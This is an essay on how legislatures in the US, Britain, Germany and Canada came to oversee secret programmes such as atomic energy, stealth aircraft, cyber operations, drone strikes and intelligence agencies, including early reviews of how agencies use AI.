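The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the importance of atomic energy obvious. On 6 September Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a bill on the subject, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed a joint committee of both chambers to study it. The Senate agreed to Vandenberg's plan without debate, but President Truman's allies in the House let it die because they wanted to keep the subject within existing committees that Democrats controlled. Congress eventually created a joint committee, and the Congressional Research Service's 2004 history of it, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, covers the rest of the dispute.

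In October 1945 the administration backed a War Department bill that would have left atomic energy largely under military control. The House sent it to the Military Affairs Committee, which approved it in November. Senators could not agree on which of their committees should handle it, and some objected that sending it to their military committee would imply that atomic energy was only a weapon. They created a special committee instead and made McMahon its chairman, though he was in his first term. Meanwhile, the White House noticed that the War Department's bill would make it hard for a president to remove the people running the programme, and Truman privately withdrew his support. McMahon's committee wrote a new bill that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a joint congressional committee to oversee it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

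In floor debates, members of both chambers argued about patents, private business and whether civilians could keep the secrets, but they hardly discussed the joint committee. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described members as torn between fear for national security and distaste for the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" that the bill gave the five commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease explains why many members accepted such a strong committee. Congress was also trying to regain power from the presidency that summer, and had just passed a law that reorganised its committees and gave them more staff.

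The bomb's visible importance thus forced Congress to legislate, but does not by itself explain the form oversight took. The dispute over military control and committee jurisdiction gave McMahon his opportunity. In their 1961 study of the joint committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal pointed out that the chairmen of four committees had handled the project's secret funding together during the war, and that their success in keeping the secret may have encouraged the bill's drafters.

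### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from the same party. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to it, and it sent identical reports to the House and Senate. If the two chambers passed different versions, members of the committee negotiated the compromise.

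The Act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Pentagon's atomic work and required every other agency to supply information on request. The committee insisted on hearing about matters before the commission decided them, so it had far more influence than if it had been told afterward. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting. Under the first such rule, it had to wait 30 days before sharing secret atomic data with another country.

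The committee could use this access because it had unusual expertise. It employed about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to four professional and six clerical aides. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join and could stay as long as they liked, so turnover was low. Several also sat on the armed services or foreign relations committees.

The committee was fairly passive for its first three years. In late 1949 it began pressing the commission to expand its programmes, and one study credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the mid-1950s Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld some information, saying it was confidential advice to President Eisenhower, and the committee fought him for years. Its Senate members confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the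 commission.

The committee was also strongly committed to nuclear technology. Green and Rosenthal thought a "positive sense of mission" was its essential feature. It defended the commission's budget against the House Appropriations Committee and promoted projects that presidents opposed. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The committee was badly placed to criticise decisions it had helped to make.

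The committee also kept its secrets from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971. He was also shocked by how close its staff were to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The 18 members were probably better informed about their subject than any other legislators who oversaw a secret programme, but the secrecy left their colleagues little basis for disagreeing with them.

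By the early 1970s power companies were running commercial reactors, and the public was asking about safety and radioactive waste. Critics argued that the commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and in 1974 Congress replaced it with two agencies. In 1976 Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of power the following January, and that September Congress passed a law abolishing it and reassigning its work (U.S. Congress, 1977).

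In the 1950s, Mike Mansfield urged the Senate to create a committee for intelligence similar to the joint committee. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* objected that control of an executive department belonged to the executive and not to Congress. The intelligence committees of the 1970s did receive the same right as the joint committee to be "fully and currently informed", and the Congressional Research Service asks why those words have had less force for them. This may be partly because no other committee in Congress competed with the joint committee over atomic energy, except on funding, and because for many years the executive did little to resist it.

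### Stealth and the cost of secrecy

Stealth aircraft are shaped to reflect radar waves away from their source. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev developed a theory for calculating how edges scatter those waves, and engineers at the American company Northrop read it in translation. Their early work was unclassified, and the Air Force shared it with a competitor. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) reports that this changed in 1977, when William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted on the strictest secrecy, partly at the urging of the National Security Agency. The Pentagon ran the F-117 attack aircraft and the bomber that became the B-2 as special access programmes. Only eight members of Congress, from the armed services and defence appropriations committees, knew about them.

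Defence Secretary Harold Brown revealed in 1980 that the United States was developing stealth technology, but the cost was still secret when the serious disputes began. In 1981 an exercise against simulated Soviet air defences showed that the stealth bomber would have to fly low as well as high, and Northrop redesigned it. Hardly anyone in Congress was in a position to ask what such a change would cost.

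Senator John Glenn complained about the money going into secret contracts and warned Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, that hiding the bomber's price was "eroding congressional support for the program". In 1986 Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Bill Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Weinberger asking for the basic cost figures on the bomber and a new cruise missile. They accepted that some programmes needed special secrecy, but thought it "essential that the maximum portion of our defense effort be conducted in the open". Weinberger released some of the figures, expecting that he would eventually have to.

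The threat behind these letters was credible because, unlike a small covert operation, a bomber required a factory, thousands of workers with security clearances, and large payments to Northrop every year. A Congress that had lost patience could refuse to fund those payments. The eventual price bore out the complaints, as the programme cost $44.7 billion and gave the Air Force about 20 aircraft.

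Journalists were investigating at the same time. Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his reporting on the Pentagon's secret budget, and Collier considers press coverage an important reason oversight expanded. It is hard to say how much Congress would have done without it. But the reporters and legislators mostly complained about money and concealment, and Congress did not need proof of lawbreaking to act.

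### The rules for special access programmes

In December 1987 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to require disclosure of some information about the B-2 bomber and to add section 119 to Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The law came ten years after the secrecy began, but a year before the public first saw the plane and more than eleven years before its first combat mission, over Yugoslavia in 1999.

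Section 119 required two annual reports to the defence committees. The first had to describe every special access programme in the Pentagon's budget, list its main milestones, and give its cost in each year so far, its estimated total cost, and its estimated cost over the next few years. The second covered new programmes. The Pentagon had to justify the special secrecy and identify existing programmes with a similar technology or purpose, so that members could ask whether they were paying for the same thing twice. To catch up on what Congress had missed, the 1987 law also required a report of the amounts requested and appropriated for secret programmes in each of the previous five years.

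Under these rules the Pentagon could still start a programme and not tell the committees until the following February. Congress closed that gap in 1990 by adding the 30-day wait for new programmes. It also generally required the Pentagon to report a change to a programme's classification 14 days in advance, rather than up to 30 days afterwards as before.

The secretary of defence can use a waiver to limit sensitive details to the chairs and ranking members, but must justify each waiver to them. This group is not much larger than the eight members who knew about stealth. The waiver covers only the reports, so the 30-day wait still applies. However, section 119 does not specify how much the notice of a new programme must reveal.

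The reporting requirements from the B-2 era are still law, as Collier writes, except that the duty to send the annual reports has lapsed. Congress reused nearly the same wording in the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, which covers the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, and another section requires similar reports from other departments.

### Cyber operations

The Pentagon set up Cyber Command in 2010 to protect its own networks and, when ordered, attack other people's networks. By then the armed services committees were receiving a classified quarterly report on clandestine military activities. The Senate committee noticed that cyber activities were missing from the report, according to the Associated Press article *Senators say military cyber ops not reported* (Salon, 2011).

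Committee staff found the omission by reading a report that an older law required the Pentagon to send. President Obama had nominated Michael Vickers to oversee defence intelligence, and the pending nomination gave them a way to press the point. The committee asked Vickers about the omission in written questions. He replied that the law specifically mentioned only human intelligence, which means spying through people, and promised to include cyber activities if the Senate confirmed him.

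In May 2011 the House proposed quarterly briefings on military cyber operations. Emptywheel's *Congress to DOD* (2011) connected the proposal to the missing entries. Congress required the briefings in January 2013. The U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* now expressly includes "clandestine cyber activities", so an official could no longer give Vickers's answer.

Congress then required notice of individual cyber operations in 2017. Mac Thornberry, who had proposed the notice rule for drone strikes four years earlier, now chaired the House Armed Services Committee. He and three colleagues from both parties introduced a cyber version that copied much of that rule almost word for word, including its deadline of 48 hours after an operation. None of the four sponsors cited an abuse or a leak in the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Thornberry, Langevin, and Stefanik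 Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Oversight Legislation*. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the bill would bring cyber "in line with the other notifications Congress already receives". The White House opposed the provision, according to Inside Defense's *White House objects to House effort to increase oversight of cyber ops*, but it became law that December as part of the annual defence bill.

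| Year enacted | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Offensive and significant defensive cyber operations | Every quarter |
| 2017 | Sensitive military cyber operations | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| 2017 | Legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
| 2017 | Use of an approved cyber weapon | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| 2019 | Cyber powers that the president delegates to the secretary of defence, and plans approved under them | Within 15 days |

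Congress added the last rule while the White House was still refusing to show members President Trump's 2018 order on cyber operations.

An operation counts as "sensitive" if the armed forces intend it to have a cyber effect on a foreign country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting. Since 2019, it must also carry at least a medium risk of certain consequences, such as political retaliation, unintended discovery or damage to others, unless the defense secretary chooses to report it anyway. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command disrupted the networks of a Russian company that spread propaganda in the United States. Under the current test, the Pentagon would have to report a similar operation if it judged the risk of Russian political retaliation to be at least medium.

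In *Military Cyber Operations*, the law professor Robert Chesney (2019) thought Congress probably added the risk test because trivial notices were taking up too much time. He also warned that the line between low and medium risk is imprecise and that the Pentagon draws it. The separate rule for cyber weapons does not fix this, because the Army's definition covers only tools intended to hurt people or physically damage property. An attack that shuts down a network may fall outside it.

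Congress also wrote these rules because it wanted the military to conduct more cyber operations. Officials had argued for years about whether a hidden cyber attack counted as a covert action and so needed a finding. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military cyber operations were traditional military activities and therefore exempt. In their report, the negotiators accused the executive of having "squandered years in interagency deliberations". The president or the secretary of defence must still authorise such an operation, but the approval need not be in writing. Chesney observes in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that the new notices pre-empted an obvious objection to this exemption.

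The arrangement also suited the armed services committees. They wrote the rules into a bill they control, and the notices go to them and the appropriations committees instead of the intelligence committees. A cyber expert quoted in the Associated Press report said committees with overlapping responsibility for military and intelligence work had fought over jurisdiction for years. Such rivalry can produce oversight without public pressure, because a committee that requires reports on a new activity strengthens its claim to oversee that activity.

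The drone rule was quick to copy, but it suits cyber operations less well. A missile strike happens at a definite moment, whereas hackers may spend months inside a foreign network before anyone orders them to disrupt it. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali 2019) argues that the 48-hour rule does not change the oversight of operations that prepare for later military action. Members may hear about such an intrusion in a quarterly briefing, but the 48-hour period starts only after an operation intended to have an effect, when it is too late to object.

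## Did other parliaments follow the same path?

Britain, Germany and Canada also let intelligence agencies work for decades before a committee of legislators had a legal right to examine them. The CIA was 29 years old when the U.S. Senate created its intelligence committee. Scandals played some part in the other three countries, but judges forced several of the main reforms in Britain and Germany, and Canada left oversight to outside experts for 33 years before it gave legislators a role.

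| Country | Prompt for the first law | First outside review | Committee of legislators | Age of the agency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Court ruling on phone tapping | Judge as commissioner, 1985 | 1994 | 85 years (MI5) |
| Germany | End of Allied surveillance rights | Commission that approves surveillance, 1968 | 1978 | 22 years (foreign intelligence service) |
| Canada | Police break-ins and arson | Committee of experts, 1984 | 2017 | 33 years (security service) |

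Canada's delay looks shorter than it was, because until 1984 the federal police had done the security service's work.

### Britain: a phone tap and a satellite

For decades, British ministers signed warrants for phone taps without a statute setting out when they could. In 1978 the trial of James Malone, an antiques dealer accused of handling stolen goods, revealed that the police had tapped his phone. He sued, and in 1979 the judge, Robert Megarry, ruled that the tap was lawful because no English law forbade it. Megarry added that the subject "cries out for legislation". Malone then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in August 1984 that Britain had violated his right to privacy because its rules on tapping were too obscure to count as law.

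Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act the following year. It made unauthorised interception a crime, but ministers still approved the warrants. A senior judge reviewed their decisions and reported to the prime minister, and a tribunal heard complaints. No member of Parliament gained access to anything secret. The European court had asked for clear law and safeguards against abuse, and the government could supply both without giving legislators a role in oversight.

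In January 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed that the British government was building a spy satellite called Zircon for about £500 million. Ministers had promised to disclose large defence projects to the Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending, after a secret upgrade to Britain's Polaris missiles reached £1 billion. Campbell alleged that they had hidden Zircon from the committee anyway. The BBC withdrew his film about the satellite, police searched its Glasgow offices, and the Speaker stopped MPs from showing the film in Parliament. The government cancelled Zircon later that year, but created no new committee. As with the American stealth bomber, the cost gave legislators a reason to complain. But MPs could not threaten the budget as Congress could, because a British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons.

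The government gave MI5, the domestic security service, a legal basis in 1989, partly because it expected to lose another case in the European court. It did not officially admit that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, existed until 1992. The Intelligence Services Act of 1994 then did the same for MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as the 1989 law had done for MI5, and created the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister chose its nine members and received its reports. The committee could examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy, but had no right to examine operations.

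Its weakness became plain after a 2007 inquiry into Britain's part in the secret transfer of terrorism suspects, when a court case over the torture of a British resident, Binyam Mohamed, showed that the committee had not seen relevant documents. The Justice and Security Act of 2013 let it examine past operations and took away the agency heads' power to refuse it information, though ministers kept that power. Parliament now appoints the members, but only from the prime minister's nominees, and the prime minister can still require the committee to remove material before it publishes. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that a report on Russian interference was due in March 2019 but did not appear until after that December's election, seemingly because of its conclusions rather than any secrets in it.

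### The strike on Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, as he drove near Raqqa in Syria. Two other men in the car also died. Britain had never used a drone to kill someone outside a military campaign it had joined, and the House of Commons had approved air strikes only in Iraq. Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons about the strike 17 days later. That was quick compared with the years American presidents had taken to acknowledge the CIA's strikes in Pakistan, but Parliament had much more trouble finding out how ministers had reached the decision.

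The Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Intelligence and Security Committee both investigated. The human rights committee examined the law, and in May 2016 it called for "urgent clarification" of the legal case for strikes outside armed conflict, according to coverage collected by Statewatch (2016). Just Security called the committee's 110-page report one of the most significant efforts by any European parliament to define a position on killing terrorists. Of the two committees, only the Intelligence and Security Committee could see the intelligence on Khan, on terms that Cameron set.

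He considered the strike part of a continuing intelligence operation and therefore outside the committee's normal powers. He agreed only to an inquiry into the threat Khan posed. The Intelligence and Security Committee received an oral briefing, two MI5 assessments, and 25 of the original intelligence reports behind them, according to its *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017). Officials refused to provide the submission that ministers had read on 1 April 2015, which the committee regarded as the central document. They also withheld material on targeting and on the risk to other people in the car.

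The raw intelligence was still useful. The committee read reports that Khan had recruited attackers and sent them bomb-making instructions, and agreed that he was a serious threat. It also noticed that the government's assessment had changed without explanation. In March 2015 government analysts had advised that killing Khan without his associate Junaid Hussain would not significantly disrupt their plots. The July assessment no longer made that link and focused on the effect of killing Khan alone. An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan.

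Without the ministerial papers, however, the committee could not assess how ministers had concluded that the threat amounted to an armed attack, according to the BBC's *'Lack of transparency' over drone strike, committee finds*. It had studied the intelligence but could not examine the decision, while the other committee had studied the law without seeing the intelligence. Since the missing papers may have held nothing damaging, the refusals are stronger evidence about the British system than about this strike.

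The committee finished its report in December 2016, but the government sent its last requests for deletions in April 2017, six days before Theresa May, by then prime minister, announced an early election. The committee normally negotiates over such requests, but this time it accepted all of them so that it could publish before Parliament dissolved. The government had committed to replying to the committee's reports within 60 days. *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s report* (Defty, 2019) found that no detailed reply had appeared after two years.

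### A committee that works for its subjects

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, employs the staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee. Since 2013 the committee has also overseen two intelligence units within that department. Both sides agreed at the time that the staff should move elsewhere, but the staff never moved. In May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) declared an "oversight crisis" and accused the Cabinet Office of continued interference.

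According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), ministers agreed in 2013 to give the committee about 15 staff and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, although the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. One of the two Cabinet Office units had grown from just over 50 staff to 116, and the other from about 100 to more than 233. The committee reported that it had at times been unable to perform its legal duties. It had met the prime minister every year for two decades, but had not met one since December 2014.

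Its remit had also become outdated. An agreement with the prime minister lists the organisations it may examine, and the government has not revised the text since 2013, though ministers added the National Cyber Force by letter in 2020. Security work has meanwhile spread to other departments, which are overseen by parliamentary committees that cannot routinely handle secrets. For example, a team that screens foreign investments for security risks sits inside a part of the Cabinet Office that the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, but the Commons business committee is responsible for scrutinising the team.

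The Cabinet Office has since agreed to the increase in money and staff that the committee requested, according to *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a written answer Dan Jarvis (2026) gave to Parliament on 15 April. In February an MP asked whether ministers would also let the committee summon witnesses and punish officials who misled it. Jarvis replied on 1 April by defending the design of the 2013 Act.

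More staff would not have helped the Intelligence and Security Committee learn of a data leak that became public in July 2025. An official had leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and in 2023 the government obtained a court order that forbade anyone to report the leak or the order itself. Ministers did not tell the committee. The judge who eventually lifted the order had worried that it shut down normal democratic accountability. After a former defence secretary questioned the committee's powers, it replied that it can look at current operations if ministers agree, but cannot demand information about them. A court had helped the government keep Parliament uninformed, whereas in Malone's case a court had forced the government to legislate.

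### Germany: judges and a parliamentary panel

West Germany wrote its first surveillance law to take over a power still held by its former occupiers. The United States, Britain and France had kept the right to intercept German mail and phone calls, and would give it up only when West Germany had its own law. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed one in 1968. People call it the G10 law because it limits Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private communications.

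The law created the G10 Commission, a small body that decides whether each proposed interception is lawful and necessary. Its members need not be legislators, but a panel of legislators appoints them. If the commission refuses, the surveillance must stop, a veto that the American intelligence committees lack. For wider oversight, chancellors had briefed an informal group of party leaders since 1956. The Bundestag replaced that group with a statutory control panel in 1978, a year after *Der Spiegel* revealed that the domestic intelligence service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager wrongly suspected of links to terrorists. The Bundestag added the panel to the constitution in 2009.

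Neither body had revealed how closely the foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked with the NSA. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. All parties ended up supporting it, but a quarter of the members can normally force such an inquiry even if the majority objects. The two largest parties were governing together at the time, which left the opposition with only a fifth of the seats, so the Bundestag temporarily lowered the threshold to 120 members. Minorities in the US Congress have no comparable right, as Democrats found when they sought records of the 2025 boat strikes.

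The inquiry ran until 2017. It established that the BND had searched its intercepts for terms supplied by the NSA, some of which targeted European governments and companies, and that the BND had also spied on friendly governments on its own initiative. The government refused to give the committee the list of NSA terms because the Americans had not agreed to its release. Instead, it let a retired judge read the list and report on it. Opposition members took the government to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against them in October 2016. The court held that the government's interest in secrecy and in working with the NSA outweighed the committee's need for the list.

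That same month the Bundestag authorised the BND to intercept foreigners' communications abroad from German soil, with lighter controls than those for Germans' communications. Foreign journalists and the campaign group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law. On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court struck it down. The court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications binds German agencies even when they spy on foreigners abroad, whereas American courts have never applied the US constitution's privacy protections that broadly.

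The court gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to write a new law and specified much of what it had to contain. The law had to require a court-like body to approve surveillance beforehand and another body to check the BND's practice. It also had to prevent a foreign agency from blocking these overseers by refusing to let its information be shared, as had happened to the committee of inquiry. The Bundestag created the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022. Six former federal judges, elected by the parliamentary control panel, approve the BND's main surveillance measures. The ruling greatly strengthened supervision of the BND, but most of the new access went to judges. Legislators choose these judges and hear from them, but still do not have access to everything the judges can see.

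### Arming drones in public

Germany also decided whether to have armed drones before it had any. In June 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the lease of five Israeli Heron TP drones, which could carry missiles but came without them. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had agreed to decide whether to arm them only after a thorough legal and ethical debate. The defence ministry opened that debate in May 2020, and the Bundestag's defence committee held a public hearing in October.

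Supporters wanted armed drones to protect German soldiers under attack in places such as Mali. Opponents feared that the drones would make force easier to use, lead to targeted killings like those carried out by the United States, and bring fully autonomous weapons closer. In December 2020 the Social Democrats' leaders refused to agree to arming the drones, saying the debate had been too short. The party's defence spokesman, who favoured arming them, resigned from that role in protest.

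The refusal lasted less than a year. The Social Democrats won the 2021 election, and in November they and their new coalition partners, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats, agreed to permit armed drones under published conditions, while rejecting killings outside the law. The agreement came three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot explain the change, though it weakened the remaining opposition. In April 2022 the budget committee released about €153 million for 140 missiles.

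Because Germany had a coalition government, a governing party could delay the weapon and had an incentive to argue about it openly. But the Bundestag also had legal powers that did not come from the coalition. Its budget committee had to approve any defence purchase above €25 million, and since a 1994 Constitutional Court ruling the armed forces have needed the Bundestag's consent for combat missions abroad. Germany was also buying drones for its army openly, whereas the CIA had armed its drones in secret and used them under a presidential finding, and Congress had no vote at either point.

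German courts did less about American drones. Two Yemenis whose relatives had died in a 2012 US drone strike argued that Germany should act against the use of Ramstein, a US air base in Germany that relays drone signals. The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad, but found that the conditions for that duty were not met.

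### Canada: experts first

Canada's reforms began in 1976 with the trial of Robert Samson, a former member of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police accused of planting a bomb. He testified that he had done worse for the force. Reporters and official inquiries then found that the force's security service had burned down a barn to prevent a meeting, broken into a left-wing news agency in Montreal, stolen a separatist party's membership list and opened mail illegally. In 1977 the federal government appointed a commission under a judge, David McDonald. In its 1981 report, the commission recommended a civilian security service, an independent review body and a joint committee of Parliament.

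Parliament adopted the first two in 1984, creating the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Security Intelligence Review Committee, but left out the third. The prime minister chose the committee's three to five members after consulting opposition leaders, and none could sit in Parliament. Members could see everything CSIS held except Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' collective deliberations. American committees have no such clear right and must often argue about who needs to know.

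The experts had an early success in 1987, when they criticised the CSIS branch that watched supposed subversives and the government disbanded it within the year. But the prime minister could choose members badly. Arthur Porter, who chaired the review committee, resigned in 2011 after a newspaper reported his dealings with an international lobbyist. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud over a hospital contract.

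A more lasting problem was that the experts could legally review only CSIS. In 2002 the United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A judicial inquiry found in 2006 that the Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him, and recommended that review cover all the agencies involved. Canada did not have such a system until July 2019, when the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced the 1984 committee. NSIRA can review CSIS, the signals intelligence agency and the security work of every other federal department.

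Canadian legislators got an intelligence oversight committee in 2017, 36 years after the McDonald Commission recommended one. The Liberals had promised it in the 2015 election, after the previous government expanded CSIS's powers. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians has members from both chambers, but legally it is not a committee of Parliament. The prime minister appoints its members and can order deletions from its reports, and ministers can refuse it some information. The 2017 law also removed committee members' immunity for revealing secrets in Parliament, a protection that members of the U.S. Congress still have when they speak in their chambers.

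In June 2024 this committee caused an uproar by reporting that some unnamed legislators were "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign interference. The report forced the issue onto the national agenda. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge leading a public inquiry, then examined the intelligence with more time and staff than the committee had. She concluded in January 2025 that there was no evidence of traitors in Parliament, and that some of the committee's findings were more definite than the intelligence justified.

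Expert bodies also keep working through elections. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee did not exist between 30 May and 16 December 2024, because Parliament had been dissolved and was then slow to choose new members. The NSIRA Secretariat's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) provides 54 staff and C$10.6 million for reviews and complaints, several times what the British committee had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Britain, where a separate commissioner's office inspects surveillance. Expert bodies, however, cannot vote down a budget or a law, so a government can ignore NSIRA with little risk unless legislators take up its findings.

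### First reviews of AI

Canada has gone furthest in examining how its own agencies use AI. On 27 October 2025 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it was opening a review of AI use across the government's security and intelligence work. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) covers how departments define, use and govern the technology, and is meant to provide a baseline for later reviews. NSIRA's staff may request access to systems and inspect some of them independently, and they could learn far more that way than from a briefing.

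No scandal prompted the review, and the known uses were modest. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, listed translation and malware detection. CSIS planned to test AI tools for transcribing audio and translating documents in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). In January 2026 NSIRA also opened a review of how the signals intelligence agency chooses its targets, but NSIRA's *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities* (2026) does not mention AI as the review's subject.

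The Bundestag has legislated on intelligence agencies' use of AI as part of a much larger expansion of their powers. At the control panel's annual public hearing on 5 October 2026, the heads of the three federal services asked for more powers, citing new threats and technology. Leisegang complained in *Operieren in der Grauzone* (2026) that the consequences for basic rights were treated as a side issue. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed the reform on 13 November over fierce resistance from the opposition, according to Hausding's report for the Bundestag, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026). The new powers include secretly entering homes and disabling servers (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, *Wo BND und Verfassungsschutz künftig hineinschauen dürfen*, 2026).

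The lawyers Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that the government used a sense of urgency to escape the usual legal standards for its AI provisions. They find it hard to understand why the law restrains the BND and the domestic service differently when, in their view, the domestic service needs the stricter control. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, had warned in July in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) that the bill would weaken independent supervision. Both are critics' readings, and the Constitutional Court has not ruled on the new law, but its 2020 judgment gives opponents a precedent that Americans challenging foreign surveillance lack.

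The closest recent work by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is an inquiry into cloud computing, which lets agencies store and analyse large amounts of data in remote data centres. The committee began the inquiry in May 2021 and delivered its report in January 2026. Both the report and the government's reply are closed to the public, according to Starmer's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), a written statement by the prime minister.

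Another British committee has been much more open about AI in general. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists gaps in British regulation of frontier AI, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of statutory powers to access models. The committee can question AI companies in public, but it has no routine access to classified material, so it cannot check what MI5 or GCHQ does with the technology.

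## Does it take a scandal to create oversight?

Congress wrote its laws on covert action and surveillance after leaks and investigations had embarrassed the government. But it also wrote rules for atomic energy, stealth aircraft and cyber operations when nobody had exposed an abuse. Political scientists have several theories about what leads legislators to look into an agency's work, and the best known concerns ordinary agencies, which the public watches.

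### Patrols, alarms and shocks

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways of overseeing an agency. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and deter breaches of its wishes. In a "fire alarm", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect the agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Congress sets up a fire alarm in advance, so it is different from a scandal. Waiting for complaints can be sensible, because it takes legislators little effort and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave.

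Grossman and Simon (2008) point out in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that the system works badly for secret programmes because so few outsiders can raise the alarm. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told them that intelligence was a "black box". *Washington Post* reporters alerted Congress to problems at Walter Reed, a military hospital, but Congress usually learns of problems in a secret programme through a leak.

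It also matters who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) reviews research showing that people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them something, but not when it wrongly grants it, and that those who complain too often are ignored. In the paper's own model, which deals with elections, a challenger's warning about an incumbent helps voters only if they can check it with almost no effort. Hardly anyone can check a claim about a secret operation. In August 1953 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* charged that American agents had engineered the coup in Iran. The charge was true, but Snider found no evidence that the CIA's overseers followed it up, probably because it came from Moscow.

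Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, developed a "shock theory" of intelligence oversight. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick 2018), a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, sets out its stages. A scandal or failure leads to a short, well-publicised investigation. Close monitoring follows, along with new laws if the shock was severe. Attention then drifts elsewhere until the next scandal. Johnson concluded that sustained media coverage triggers the investigations, though he acknowledged that Edward Snowden's leaks produced months of front-page stories but only a modest legislative response.

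The committees also conduct oversight when there has been no shock. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, counted roughly three years of intense, scandal-driven investigation between 1975 and 2003. For the rest of that time, oversight was a form of patrolling that depended on the few members who cared enough to do it.

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart argues that oversight is weak because members of Congress want to be re-elected and work on intelligence rarely helps. Farmers are concentrated in states such as Iowa, so senators from those states learn farm policy and join the agriculture committee, but people who care about intelligence are scattered across the country. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed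 ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart concedes that hearing counts miss the phone calls and private warnings that make up much of oversight.

A scandal temporarily changes these incentives. Grossman and Simon argue that members can win public credit for overseeing intelligence only when they respond to an alarm. Even then, the reward may be small. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to reform its committees, and Representative John Murtha said, "I haven't had one person at home ask me about this stuff."

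Archival records suggest that Congress was paying attention to the CIA before 1974. The political scientist David Barrett spent ten years searching legislators' private papers and the work diaries of the CIA's liaison with Congress. *The CIA and Congress*, Snider's (2006) review of Barrett's book, reports that the agency's director, Allen Dulles, appeared 27 times before 16 committees in 1958 alone. The overseers knew that covert action took almost two-thirds of the agency's resources, and they supported its rapid growth.

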